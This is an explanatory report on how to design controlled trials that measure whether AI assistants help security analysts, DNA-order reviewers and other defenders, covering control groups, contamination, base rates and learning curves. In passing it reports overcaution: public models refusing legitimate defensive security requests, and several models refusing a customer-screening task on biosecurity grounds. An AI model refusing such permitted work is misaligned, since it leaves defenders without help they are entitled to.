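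Forbidding AI can also slow down analysts who are used to it, if their own query-writing has gotten rusty. They might need 33 minutes per alert instead of 30, which would raise the measured saving to 13/33 = 39%. Part of that saving comes from the control group losing a familiar tool. That part belongs in the estimate if the SOC is considering whether to withdraw AI from its analysts, but not if it is considering whether to introduce AI to analysts who have never had it.

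Allowing the control group only the AI features in existing products suits a SOC that bans public chatbots and enforces the ban. The result overstates the gain for a SOC where analysts use chatbots anyway, and understates it for one whose cheaper licences don't include those features. The result can also become outdated within months, because a vendor may add a feature in a routine update, even mid-trial. The designer should record the licences and settings at the start and check them every week.

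The public-model rule suits a laboratory's release decision, or a purchase by a SOC that lets its analysts use chatbots freely. Readers who take the 17% as the value of AI in general will underestimate that value by half. The figure is also too low for a SOC that won't send customer data to an outside service. Worry about this is common, and all but one of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed distrusted LLM providers.

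The rule on how much AI the control group may use goes out of date faster than the other rules for the control condition. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on days 28 and 35, and the researchers gave them to the AI group. In a defender trial whose control group may use public models, similar releases would improve that group's performance partway through and reduce the measured gain. The designer can fix the list of permitted models for the whole trial, or let it change and report results separately for each period. A fixed list gives a clearer answer about one particular comparison, but letting the list change is closer to what defenders would do.

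Comparing the assistant with its previous version measures only the effect of the upgrade, which is useful to a customer that already has the product. A newcomer who reads the 9% as the whole benefit will think a good product is hardly worth having. The estimate remains valid for those two versions, but it is no longer useful in practice once customers can't get the older one. The comparison also requires both versions to stay the same during the trial. Providers can change a model or its safety filters without telling anyone, so the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted guaranteed access to fixed versions.

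If the budget allows, a smaller second control group without AI can show how much of the total benefit the analysts already had.

### When vetted defenders get a less restricted model

Developers train and filter their public models to refuse some security requests because the answers could help an intruder. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

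OpenAI responded in February 2026 by introducing a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI says that approved defenders get fewer refusals from its automated filters when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware, take apart compiled programs, write detection rules or check patches. The filters still block activities such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

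The programme has several levels, and the models at the higher levels differ in more than what they refuse. The top tiers first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI describes as a version that "lowers the refusal boundary" and has extra training in cyber work. In May, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that secure critical infrastructure, while ordinary GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access remained the main option for most defensive tasks. *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI updated the specialised model in June to make it more permissive and more capable. OpenAI says the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber.

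In a trial of special access, the control group's public version should keep its normal filters on. An invented example shows why. Analysts take 60 minutes to examine a suspicious program with their usual tools, and 36 minutes if a model helps. The public version refuses 40% of these requests, and an analyst who meets a refusal loses 3 minutes before doing the work by hand. The control group's average is then

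$$0.6 \times 36 + 0.4 \times 63 = 46.8 \text{ minutes}$$

Suppose that the special version is no more capable but never refuses, so its users take 36 minutes every time. The trial's result depends on the control:

| Control group | Control's minutes | Saving from special access |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tools without AI | 60 | 40% |
| Usual tools and the public version | 46.8 | 23% |
| The same, after dropping the tasks it refuses | 36 | 0% |

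Of these, 23% is the figure to use for the access decision. The 40% includes help that defenders can get from the public version without vetting. The 0% could easily happen by accident if a designer tries out the tasks on the public version first and replaces the ones that "don't work", since those are the tasks that special access is for.

When a model refuses a request, some analysts will rephrase it or try a competitor's model instead of going back to manual work. The control group should be allowed to do both if defenders can in their jobs, because special access would be less useful if a rival model answered half of the refused requests. The trial team should also supply the control group's accounts, because people who qualify for the trial may already have special access to the tested product through their employers and would otherwise use it in the control group.

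Refusal rates can change during a trial. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse more often after an update. If the refusal rate in the example rose from 40% to 60%, the control group's average would rise to 52.2 minutes and the saving to 31%, even though the special version had not improved. Sending the public version a fixed set of test requests each week would reveal such a change. McCaslin and colleagues ask for evaluation reports to state the exact model version and the active safeguards, and an uplift trial needs to report these for both groups.

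Because the specialised models are both more permissive and more capable, a trial with two groups can't show which property helped. Adding a third group would help to separate them. One group could use ordinary GPT-5.5, another GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and the third GPT-5.5-Cyber. The difference between the first two groups would come from the relaxed filters. The difference between the last two would still reflect both extra capability and extra permissiveness, but it would show whether the specialised model is worth offering to people who already have Trusted Access. The CyberGym scores can't show this, because they measure what an agent does without an analyst.

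### Keeping forbidden AI out of the control group

Contamination occurs when control participants use AI that the protocol forbids. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected it to be much more common in AI trials than in drug trials, since patients in a control group probably can't obtain the drug on their own. A related problem is spillover, in which control participants get help from the AI indirectly, for example when a colleague who has the assistant shares its output.

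Hong and colleagues used several layers of protection:

- They supplied the laptops and phones, and blocked AI tools on these as well as on the network.
- They put the two groups in separate rooms, and gave participants access to the study's tools only during sessions.
- They recorded search histories and chat logs.
- They asked about AI use in an exit survey.

Four of the 76 control participants reported occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of sessions, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The survey may have missed people who used AI but didn't want to admit it. The rules also forbade studying the topic or consulting AI at home, where no firewall could enforce them.

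This scheme needs some changes in a SOC. Blocking websites won't disable an AI feature inside the log platform, so an administrator has to switch it off for control accounts and check that it stays off. Locked-down laptops can also remove scripts and saved queries that analysts normally use, so the control group would no longer have its usual tools. A virtual desktop with the analysts' usual software and a block list would avoid this. Phones are harder to deal with, but researchers can ask participants to leave them outside if the trial runs in short supervised sessions.

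Spillover is most likely to happen through colleagues, because a usual-tools control lets participants consult them. The designer can assign each group its own senior analyst to answer questions, and ask them to follow the group's AI rule. Scheduling the groups on different shifts also helps, provided both groups work a similar mix of days and nights. Otherwise a difference between shifts could look like an effect of the assistant.

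Logs are useful even if nobody reviews them until the end of the trial. They show visits to AI sites on trial devices, large blocks of pasted text and, in trials that permit some AI, how much each participant used. They don't show AI use on personal phones, so some of the experts suggested an amnesty period after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. Researchers should wait until after the final payment, then ask which tool participants used, on roughly how many tasks and for what, because a general question such as "Did you follow the protocol?" encourages participants to say yes.

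How a trial pays participants affects how much they cheat. A bonus for speed and accuracy encourages the effort that analysts would make in a real incident, but it also rewards a control participant who secretly uses a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues report that several experts preferred offering incentives for compliance rather than relying on detection alone. A trial could pay participants mostly for completing the sessions under the rules and keep the performance bonus small.

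Removing rule-breakers from the data, as the experts also suggested, can bias the result. Participants who use a forbidden chatbot may be those who are struggling or those who benefit most from AI. Removing them from only the control group makes the two groups less alike. The main result should therefore come from an intention-to-treat analysis. A second analysis can exclude the rule-breakers as a check, as in the laboratory trial.

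A rule is easiest to enforce when participants have no reason to break it. If the decision calls for a control group that can use public chatbots, chatbot use isn't contamination, and the researchers only have to keep that group from using the tested assistant.

### How contamination shrinks the result

Let $c$ be the share of control participants who get the full benefit of AI despite the rules. The control group's average is then a mixture of scores with and without AI:

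$$\bar{Y}_{\text{control}} = (1-c)\,\bar{Y}(0) + c\,\bar{Y}(1)$$

Subtracting this from the treatment group's average, $\bar{Y}(1)$, gives

$$\text{measured effect} = (1-c) \times \text{true effect}$$

If an assistant cuts task time by 30%, from 30 minutes to 21, and a fifth of the control group uses AI that is just as good, the control group will average 28.2 minutes instead of 30. The measured saving is then 7.2 minutes instead of 9, which is 0.8 × 30% = 24% of the true 30 minutes. Percentages are usually calculated from the control group's observed average, which gives 7.2/28.2 = 25.5%. Multiplying the true saving by 0.8 is therefore exact for minutes but slightly off for percentages calculated in the usual way.

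Few rule-breakers will get the full benefit of AI. Some will use a weaker model, or use AI only occasionally. If they get a fraction $b$ of the benefit on average, the measured effect is $(1 - cb)$ times the true one. With $c = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the true saving of 30% would be measured as 27%. In the laboratory trial, even if the four participants who admitted using AI had received its full benefit in a quarter of their sessions, $cb$ would have been 4/76 × 0.25 = 0.013. Unless many others used AI without admitting it, contamination can't explain why the trial found so little uplift.

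Researchers can solve the formula for the true saving to see how much contamination might matter. Suppose a trial measures a 24% saving and 10% of the control group admits to using AI throughout, but the real share could be 25% based on the logs. The true saving would then be between 27% (24/0.9) and 32% (24/0.75). Researchers should report this range alongside the measured result, not in place of it, because it depends on guesses about how much the rule-breakers gained.

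Treatment participants who ignore the assistant also reduce the measured effect, but that isn't necessarily an error. Analysts in a SOC that buys the assistant can ignore it too, as most did at first in the university SOC. For a purchase decision, the average should include participants who ignored the assistant if the trial reproduces the conditions in which people would decide whether to use it.

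### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people won't join a trial that may leave them without AI. METR (2026) describes how this undermined an experiment with software developers, a follow-up to its 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. From August 2025, 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even for only about half of the work.

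In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

In the raw results, AI cut the time per task by 18% among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among newly recruited developers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers these estimates probably too low and calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown. The missing people and tasks are the ones for which developers expected AI to help most. This makes a downward bias likely, but its size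 is unknown because such expectations can be wrong, as they were in METR's first trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline.

Some invented figures show how the bias works in a trial of analysts. Of 100 eligible analysts, 60 would save 20% of their time with AI and 40 enthusiasts would save 45%, which averages 30%. If half of the enthusiasts decline, the remaining 80 save

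$$\frac{60 \times 20\% + 20 \times 45\%}{80} \approx 26\%$$

Random assignment doesn't correct this, because both groups contain too few enthusiasts. If a fifth of the control group also secretly uses AI, the measured saving falls to about 0.8 × 26% = 21%. Both problems lower the measured saving, and both get worse as people become more attached to AI.

METR's evidence comes from programmers who chose their own tasks, and SOC analysts may behave differently. An employer can assign analysts to a trial during working hours, though ethics rules may still require their consent. Analysts also don't choose which alerts arrive, so a trial can give them a fixed set, which prevents them from holding back the ones they would rather handle with AI. Most of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' interviews didn't trust AI with incident analysis, which suggests that many would still be willing to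 work a day without it. The university analyst who no longer worked tickets without the assistant might not agree to that.

METR is considering fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Assigning each person to AI or no AI for the whole trial would stop participants from picking tasks based on whether AI is allowed, but METR expects it to deter even more people. A control group that keeps its usual chatbot would lose fewer volunteers, since nobody would have to work without AI.

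Whichever rule the designer chooses, recruiters should ask candidates how often they use AI and how much time they think it saves them, before explaining the assignment. Researchers can then compare the answers of those who join and those who decline to see whether enthusiasts are underrepresented. If they are, the researchers can give the remaining enthusiasts more weight in the average. In the example, counting each of the 20 who stayed as two people restores the 30%, if those who stayed gain as much from AI as those who left.

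## Control groups for biosecurity defenders

In a biosecurity trial, a "no AI" rule can deprive the control group of a standard scientific tool. A biologist working on a vaccine might lose the software that predicts a protein's shape, which is AI but not a chatbot. A SOC analyst under the same rule mostly loses a chatbot and a few features of the log platform.

### What three kinds of defender already use

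| Job | Usual tools and help | AI that may already be among them |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged DNA orders | Screening software, sequence databases, customer records, watchlists, publication searches, in-house experts | Software that classifies sequences or gathers evidence about customers |
| Investigating outbreaks | Surveillance feeds, case lists, interview questionnaires, statistical software, reference laboratories | Models that pick out unusual patterns in case reports |
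| Developing diagnostics and countermeasures | Bioinformatics pipelines, genome databases, protein-structure prediction, laboratory tests | Structure predictors such as AlphaFold |

Many biologists were using AlphaFold before ChatGPT existed. If a trial of a new research assistant bans "AI" for the control group but lets the treatment group keep AlphaFold, the assistant's measured benefit will include AlphaFold's contribution. Banning only general-purpose language models is a better rule, if the decision calls for a ban at all. New tools will make it even harder to decide which tools to ban. According to a November 2026 round-up in Homeland Security News Wire, the start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

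Order review is the easiest of the three jobs to describe, because companies have documented much of it. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) divides it into sequence screening, in which software looks for sequences of concern, and customer screening, in which the company checks who is ordering. If the software flags an order, staff follow up to check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes an industry protocol under which the company's bioinformatics experts review the flagged sequence.

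*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes the follow-up, drawing on forms and guidance from IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that supports DNA screening. A reviewer compares the customer's name with government watchlists, checks that the email and shipping addresses match the institution, and looks for publications or grants that fit the order. A biosafety officer at the customer's institution may also sign a form to confirm approval. Several screening programs sort flagged sequences by level of risk, but the levels differ between programs, and using them to make a decision takes expertise. Some companies have trained customer service staff on a dozen invented customers that IBBIS wrote for the purpose.

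Most of the money goes to following up on flagged orders. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of £0.53 per flagged order for screening the sequence and £73 for checking the customer. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), on the revision of US government guidance, reports that many commenters named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost, because it needs expert staff. An AI assistant for reviewers could save a lot of that money.

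Usual practice varies between suppliers. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, ordered diagnostic test material from one supplier, which flagged the order and asked for follow-up checks. NIST then sent the same order to other suppliers and found that their processes differed. Screening tools will also change soon. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), a policy issued in November 2026 and fully in force from October 2027 will require recipients of US federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that use a NIST-verified screening program, verify customers and report flagged orders. A supplier choosing an assistant for the next three years should therefore give its control group a screening program and procedures that will meet the new rules, even if its staff don't use them yet.

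Outbreak investigators have fewer fixed procedures, and more of their information arrives late or is contradictory. Their control group needs a case list with gaps, the standard interview questionnaire, statistical software, and someone at a reference laboratory who can confirm or correct an early result. Diagnostics developers need their own pipelines and saved scripts for the same reason SOC analysts need their saved queries.

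### The nearest evidence on order review

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of AI assistance in any of these jobs. The closest study is Acelas and colleagues' comparison of language models with human screeners. They built 41 customer profiles from researchers found in publications, patents and news articles, and gave each one a simulated order. Screeners had to confirm the customer's affiliation, the type of institution and the email domain, check sanctions lists and find relevant past work. Five models did this with web search alone and again with connections to a US sanctions database and two sources of publication records.

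The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the database connections, was right on 90.2% of the checks that could raise a flag, compared with 89.0% for the humans. The humans took 15.6 minutes per customer, which cost $14.04. The model took 1.3 minutes, and a person then spent about 1.2 minutes reading its report and deciding what to do with the order, which brought the total to 2.5 minutes and $1.18.

These figures compare a model with people, so they don't measure uplift. Acelas and colleagues timed the human review of the model's reports but did not score the reviewers' decisions. A company thinking of buying the tool needs to know whether a reviewer who spends 1.2 minutes on a report catches its errors or approves it without noticing them.

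The human side of the comparison was also weaker than a real review team. Two of the paper's authors did the screening. Both knew the field, and one builds screening software, but neither had training in the task, and they worked from an earlier version of the instructions. The researchers had repeatedly refined the models' instructions on ten practice profiles. They expect trained screeners would do better than the two authors did. If, hypothetically, trained staff with good software took 8 minutes per customer, the time saving would be 69% instead of 84%.

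Database access also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest and lowest overall scores among the AI models, passing 89.8% of tests with the extra connections and 83.7% with web search alone. Sanctions lists are hard to search on the web because they are usually available only as downloads or through a direct connection. A company can buy sanctions-screening software without buying a language model. If a trial gave the assistant a direct connection while the control group had to search for the list in a browser, part of the measured gain would come from the connection.

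Some of the humans' errors came from skipping the remaining checks after confirming that a customer's institution was on a sanctions list. On the job, this is a sensible shortcut. It saves time and probably doesn't change the decision, since the reviewer already has a reason to stop the order. A trial that scores the final decision would not count the skipped checks as errors.

With 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only differences in flag accuracy of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more, so the near-tie doesn't show that the model and the humans were equally good. The main set of profiles also didn't include anyone trying to deceive the screener. In a separate test with one fabricated customer, all ten model configurations identified most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the fake institution as genuine. The researchers had to leave out several models, including GPT-5,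 because they frequently refused the screening task on biosecurity grounds. The tested models date from before November 2025, and newer ones may do better in all these respects.

### Outbreaks and countermeasures

The most relevant test for outbreak work is of Epira, an automated interviewer that combines a language model with fixed rules to keep the interview on the approved questionnaire. *Design and Evaluation of Epira* (Asnani, Fazliani and colleagues, 2026) reports 864 interviews with simulated patients who had measles or gonorrhoea, using two models, each with and without the rules. With the rules and a model that runs on local computers, Epira recorded 88.9% of the required information and 60.1% of the patients' contacts. Without the rules, the two models recorded 31 to 42 percentage points less of the required information than they did with them.

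That difference is the effect of the rules. It doesn't show a gain over ordinary contact tracing, because both conditions used AI. The chatbots without rules also had only minimal instructions, while a human contact tracer would have a questionnaire. Nobody measured how many contacts a trained interviewer would have found in the same cases, so it is unclear whether finding 60% of contacts is good. Asnani and colleagues also asked 72 volunteers to play patients, without random assignment. The volunteers clearly preferred Epira to a long online form (4.26 on a five-point scale) and on average slightly disagreed that they would rather have a human interviewer (2.60, where 3 is neutral). The appropriate control depends on whether a health department would otherwise send people a form or telephone them.

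*EpiQAL* (2026) tests language models on epidemiology questions, some of which they can answer from a supplied passage. Its scores may help a trial designer choose a model, but it does not test human investigators, with or without their case lists. There is even less evidence on diagnostics and countermeasures. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial involved related techniques, but its participants were novices without the training or software of a countermeasure team.

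### Physicians with their usual resources

Medicine has run the kind of trial that biosecurity lacks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use whatever they normally used for clinical care, such as Google or UpToDate, a medical reference service, but the researchers told the control group not to use language models. This was a usual-tools control with one tool removed. The removal made little difference to most participants in late 2023, since 29 of the 50 had never used the chatbot or used it less than once a month.

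Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, based on real patients whose records had never been public. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know the groups scored the whole answer:

| | GPT-4 and usual resources | Usual resources | Estimated difference (95% CI) |
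|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 76% | 74% | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Median time per case | 519 seconds | 565 seconds | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 makes no difference.

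GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, an estimated 16 points better than the control group. Anyone who had seen only that comparison would have expected physicians with GPT-4 to improve a great deal. Acelas and colleagues' study also compares a model working alone with people working alone, so it could mislead in the same way. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may not have known how to prompt the model well, but as the review notes, the trial didn't test any explanation for the gap.

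Later trials kept the same control condition but changed the task or the tool. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 physicians worked through five cases on treating and managing patients, half with conventional resources alone and half with GPT-4 as well. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that trial's result as a gain of 6.5 percentage points with GPT-4 (95% CI 2.7 to 10.2), with about 119 seconds more spent per case. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) responded to the gap that Goh and colleagues had found by building a version of GPT-4 meant to collaborate with physicians on a diagnosis and testing it in a randomised trial.

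GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of these gains is out of date, but the trial design is still useful. A biosecurity trial can likewise give the control group its ordinary resources, use unpublished cases and blind the graders. It should measure both time and quality, since GPT-4 improved physicians' management decisions but slowed them down, and measuring time alone would have shown only the slowdown.

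The physician trial's results transfer poorly to DNA order review. Goh and colleagues gave physicians a summary of each patient, so the physicians did not have to find information, which takes up much of an order reviewer's time. An assistant might therefore save reviewers more time than it saved the physicians. But customers may lie about who they are, which patients rarely do. Every patient in the trial also had something wrong with them, while nearly every flagged DNA order comes from a legitimate scientist. An average score is therefore a poor summary of order review, though it is a reasonable summary of the physicians' work.

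### A trial of order review

Suppose a group of DNA suppliers is deciding whether to buy an assistant that gathers evidence about customers with flagged orders. They recruit 40 people who already review such orders, and a statistician randomly assigns 20 to each trial group, randomizing customer service staff and specialists separately within each company. Students would be easier to recruit, but they don't know the companies' rules and would probably gain more from the assistant than its real users would.

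| Resource | Control group | Assistant group |
|---|---|---|
| Screening result with its risk level | Yes | Yes |
| Customer records and order forms | Yes | Yes |
| Watchlist and identity-checking software | Yes | Yes |
| Web search and publication databases | Yes | Yes |
| Written rules and case examples | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist to consult | Yes | Yes |
| General chatbot | If staff may use one at work | Same as control |
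| Tested assistant | No | Yes |

If some companies use AI-assisted customer checks already, their control participants keep them.

Each person reviews 30 orders, 24 harmless and 6 concerning. An order is concerning if the customer's identity, affiliation or stated purpose fails scrutiny, so the company's rules forbid shipping it. Experienced reviewers from outside the trial agree on the right answer for each order beforehand. The trial needs no dangerous sequence, because the screening results can be mocked up and nothing is made or shipped.

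The customers are harder to invent because an assistant that searches the web will find nothing about a fictional scientist. If the harmless customers are real people and the concerning ones are fictional, reviewers can tell them apart by how much the search returns. The safest solution is to make every customer fictional and put their web pages, publications and company records in a closed collection that both groups search. Building the collection takes work, but using only fictional customers also protects real researchers from being linked to a suspicious order.

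The harmless customers should include people who are hard to verify. Acelas and colleagues could only include researchers with a public record, which leaves out many students, technicians and new companies. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, and that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. An assistant that treats a missing record as a warning sign could judge professors at famous universities correctly and still delay much legitimate work.

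Reviewers can clear an order, hold it or ask the customer for documents. If they ask for documents, they get a prepared reply and then make a final decision. The trial team records minutes of active work and counts days spent waiting for the customer separately. Active work includes the time reviewers spend reading and correcting the assistant's report, as well as the time specialists spend on orders referred to them. Specialist time is included because an assistant can make reviewers look faster by causing them to refer more orders. If the share they refer rises from 10% to 20%, and each referral takes a specialist 30 minutes, that adds an average of 3 minutes per order.

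Each group has its own specialist to prevent spillover between groups. The two specialists swap groups halfway through, because otherwise a difference in their skill would look like an effect of the assistant. They should not discuss earlier orders after the swap.

The main results are minutes per order, the share of concerning orders reviewers wrongly clear, and the share of harmless orders they wrongly hold. If a specialist stops an order that the first reviewer would have cleared, the team has caught it.

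### How accuracy can hide missed cases

Here are invented results for this trial, in which each group makes 600 decisions:

| | Control group | Assistant group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per order | 16 | 7 |
| Concerning orders wrongly cleared | 12 of 120 (10%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Harmless orders wrongly held | 48 of 480 (10%) | 24 of 480 (5%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |

Reviewers who use the assistant take less than half the time and are slightly more accurate overall, but they miss twice as many concerning orders. Overall accuracy rises because harmless orders outnumber concerning ones by four to one, so the drop in false alarms is larger than the increase in misses.

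In real work the imbalance is much greater. If $p$ is the share of flagged orders that are concerning, $m$ the share of those that reviewers wrongly clear and $h$ the share of harmless orders that they wrongly hold, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-m) + (1-p)(1-h)$$

Suppose that a company handles 10,000 flagged orders a year and 10 of them are concerning, so $p = 0.001$. This base rate is invented too. If the error rates from the trial carry over, a year looks like this:

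| | Usual tools | Usual tools and assistant | Clear every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning orders cleared, of 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless orders held, of 9,990 | 999 | about 500 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

A reviewer who approved everything without looking would have the highest accuracy. Doubling the misses lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, a difference that would disappear if the figure were rounded for a report. The company would save 1,500 hours of staff time and spare 500 legitimate customers a delay, but it would clear one more concerning order each year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what harm the order could do, and the company should decide before the trial how large an increase in misses would rule out the purchase.

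The share of held orders that are truly concerning doesn't carry over from the trial to the company either. It is 69% in the control group (108 of 156) but only 0.9% over a year at the company (9 of 1,008).

Using the real base rate in the trial would avoid these conversions but would leave too few concerning orders to measure misses. Six hundred orders would contain 0.6 concerning ones on average, and collecting 120 for one group would require every order the company flags in twelve years. Even with 120 per group, the 10-point difference in the invented results has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19 points if every decision is independent. The interval is wider when the analysis allows for some reviewers being consistently more careful than others.

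Raising the share of concerning orders to 20% also has a drawback. Reviewers who find a bad order every hour or two will stay alert, but those who see one every few years may not, especially if the assistant has reported "no concerns" on the last thousand orders. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts were much more likely to miss an attack when the agent had wrongly cleared it. If seeing correct reports for a long time makes reviewers rely on them more, the 20% trial will understate how many concerning orders the assistant causes them to miss.

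A lower share of concerning orders would be more realistic but take much more work. To include 120 concerning orders, the control group would need 6,000 orders and 1,600 hours of work at 2%, compared with 600 orders and 160 hours at 20%. A reasonable compromise is to run the main trial at 20%, then add occasional test orders to the normal queue for several months, with the staff's general consent and a block that prevents anything from shipping. Carter and colleagues report that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium is developing customer profiles for testing suppliers' screening systems, which could supply some of these orders. If a randomly chosen half of the reviewers have the assistant during those months, the company can also check whether they miss more concerning orders as they get used to it.

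## Training and practice before measurement starts

Half of the reviewers in that trial would use the assistant for the first time on the day the trial began, while the other half would keep using software they had used for years. A control group working with its usual tools nearly always has this advantage of familiarity. If a trial ends before the treatment group has learned to use the assistant well, the measured gain is smaller than the gain the organisation would get after a few weeks of use.

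### What a short trial measures

Suppose that control analysts take a steady 30 minutes a case with their usual tools. Analysts who also have the assistant take

$$t_k = 24 + 12e^{-(k-1)/5}$$

minutes on their $k$-th case. The 24 is the time they take once they are practised. The second term is the time they lose to inexperience, which starts at 12 minutes and shrinks by about 18% with each case. The result of the trial depends on how many cases it includes:

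| Cases measured | Average with the assistant | Compared with 30 minutes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 36.0 minutes | 20% slower | What happens if staff first open the assistant during a real incident? |
| The first 4 | 33.1 minutes | 10% slower | What will the first afternoon be like? |
| The first 20 | 27.2 minutes | 9% faster | How much time will analysts save while they are learning? |
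| Long run | 24.0 minutes | 20% faster | How much will a SOC save over a contract of several years? |

All four figures are correct for the same assistant. Analysts with the assistant become faster than the control group on the fifth case, and by the tenth they have made up the time they lost on the first four. Each analyst loses about 66 minutes in total to learning. That is trivial for someone who will handle 1,000 cases, but an incident responder who uses the assistant on ten cases a year would save less than 3 minutes over the whole first year.

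A designer who wants the long-run figure from a short trial can give the treatment group practice first. After ten practice cases, the next four take 25.2 minutes on average, so the trial would show a 16% time saving instead of a 10% slowdown.

*Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity, models learning with a curve of the same shape. After time $\tau$, a person has reached a share $1 - e^{-\rho\tau}$ of the full benefit, where $\rho$ is that person's learning rate. In the example above, $\rho$ is 1/5 per case. According to the paper, people with programming experience should get used to coding agents quickly, and others should vary more. These differences matter a good deal in a short trial. If $\rho$ were 1/2 per case, the treatment group would be only 2% slower over the first four cases, and if it were 1/15, the group would be 16% slower. With either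 learning rate, the group would end up 20% faster.

### Training that favours the assistant

The bias reverses if the control group has to learn something too. Suppose the researchers have everyone use an unfamiliar test console, which adds 12 minutes to a control analyst's first case and an amount that shrinks at the formula's rate to each later case. The assistant finds the right screens by itself, so the treatment group's times don't change. On the first case, the control group takes 42 minutes and the treatment group takes 36, so the assistant appears to save 14% of the time, even though it made analysts 20% slower on that case when the tools were familiar.

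Coaching can have the same effect. A vendor's trainer might spend an hour showing the treatment group how the assistant handles some sample alerts, and also teach them which log fields to check. If that knowledge takes 3 minutes off every case, with or without the assistant, the treatment group needs 21 minutes per case and the measured saving is 30% instead of 20%. If the control group also spent an hour being coached on the same alerts, using its own tools, its time would fall to 27 minutes and the measured difference would return to the true 6 minutes.

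### METR's trial of software developers

The best-documented argument about practice concerns programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

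Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (METR's confidence interval is 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The developers knew their code far better than they knew Cursor, which only 44% had used before. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, suggested that learning to use AI well is much harder than people expect, and that the developers were still learning during the trial. He noted that one of the developers who gained most from AI also had the most experience with Cursor.

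Becker and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference, but this check is weak because it left little data. The developers completed 136 such tasks in total, an average of 8.5 each.

The evidence on hours of use is also fragile. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor, but the one person with more than 50 hours was roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their hours and had actually used Cursor for more than 100. AI had slowed that developer down, and including both people brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

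Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied to Willison that inexperience doesn't explain why this trial came out differently, because other trials had found speedups among developers who had no more experience with their tools. More than 90% of the developers in this trial had used language models before, and most already worked in the editor that Cursor is based on. The expert forecasters also knew how much experience the developers had. Rush accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial couldn't test.

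The results are therefore evidence against a short learning curve like the invented one, where most of the loss is gone after ten cases, but they provide little evidence about a long one. Hours of use also might not have helped much because the developers couldn't tell when the AI was slowing them down, so they had little reason to stop using it in those cases. They were free to work without it, and could have avoided most of the loss if they had noticed. This suggests that practice in a trial of analysts should include feedback on time and errors.

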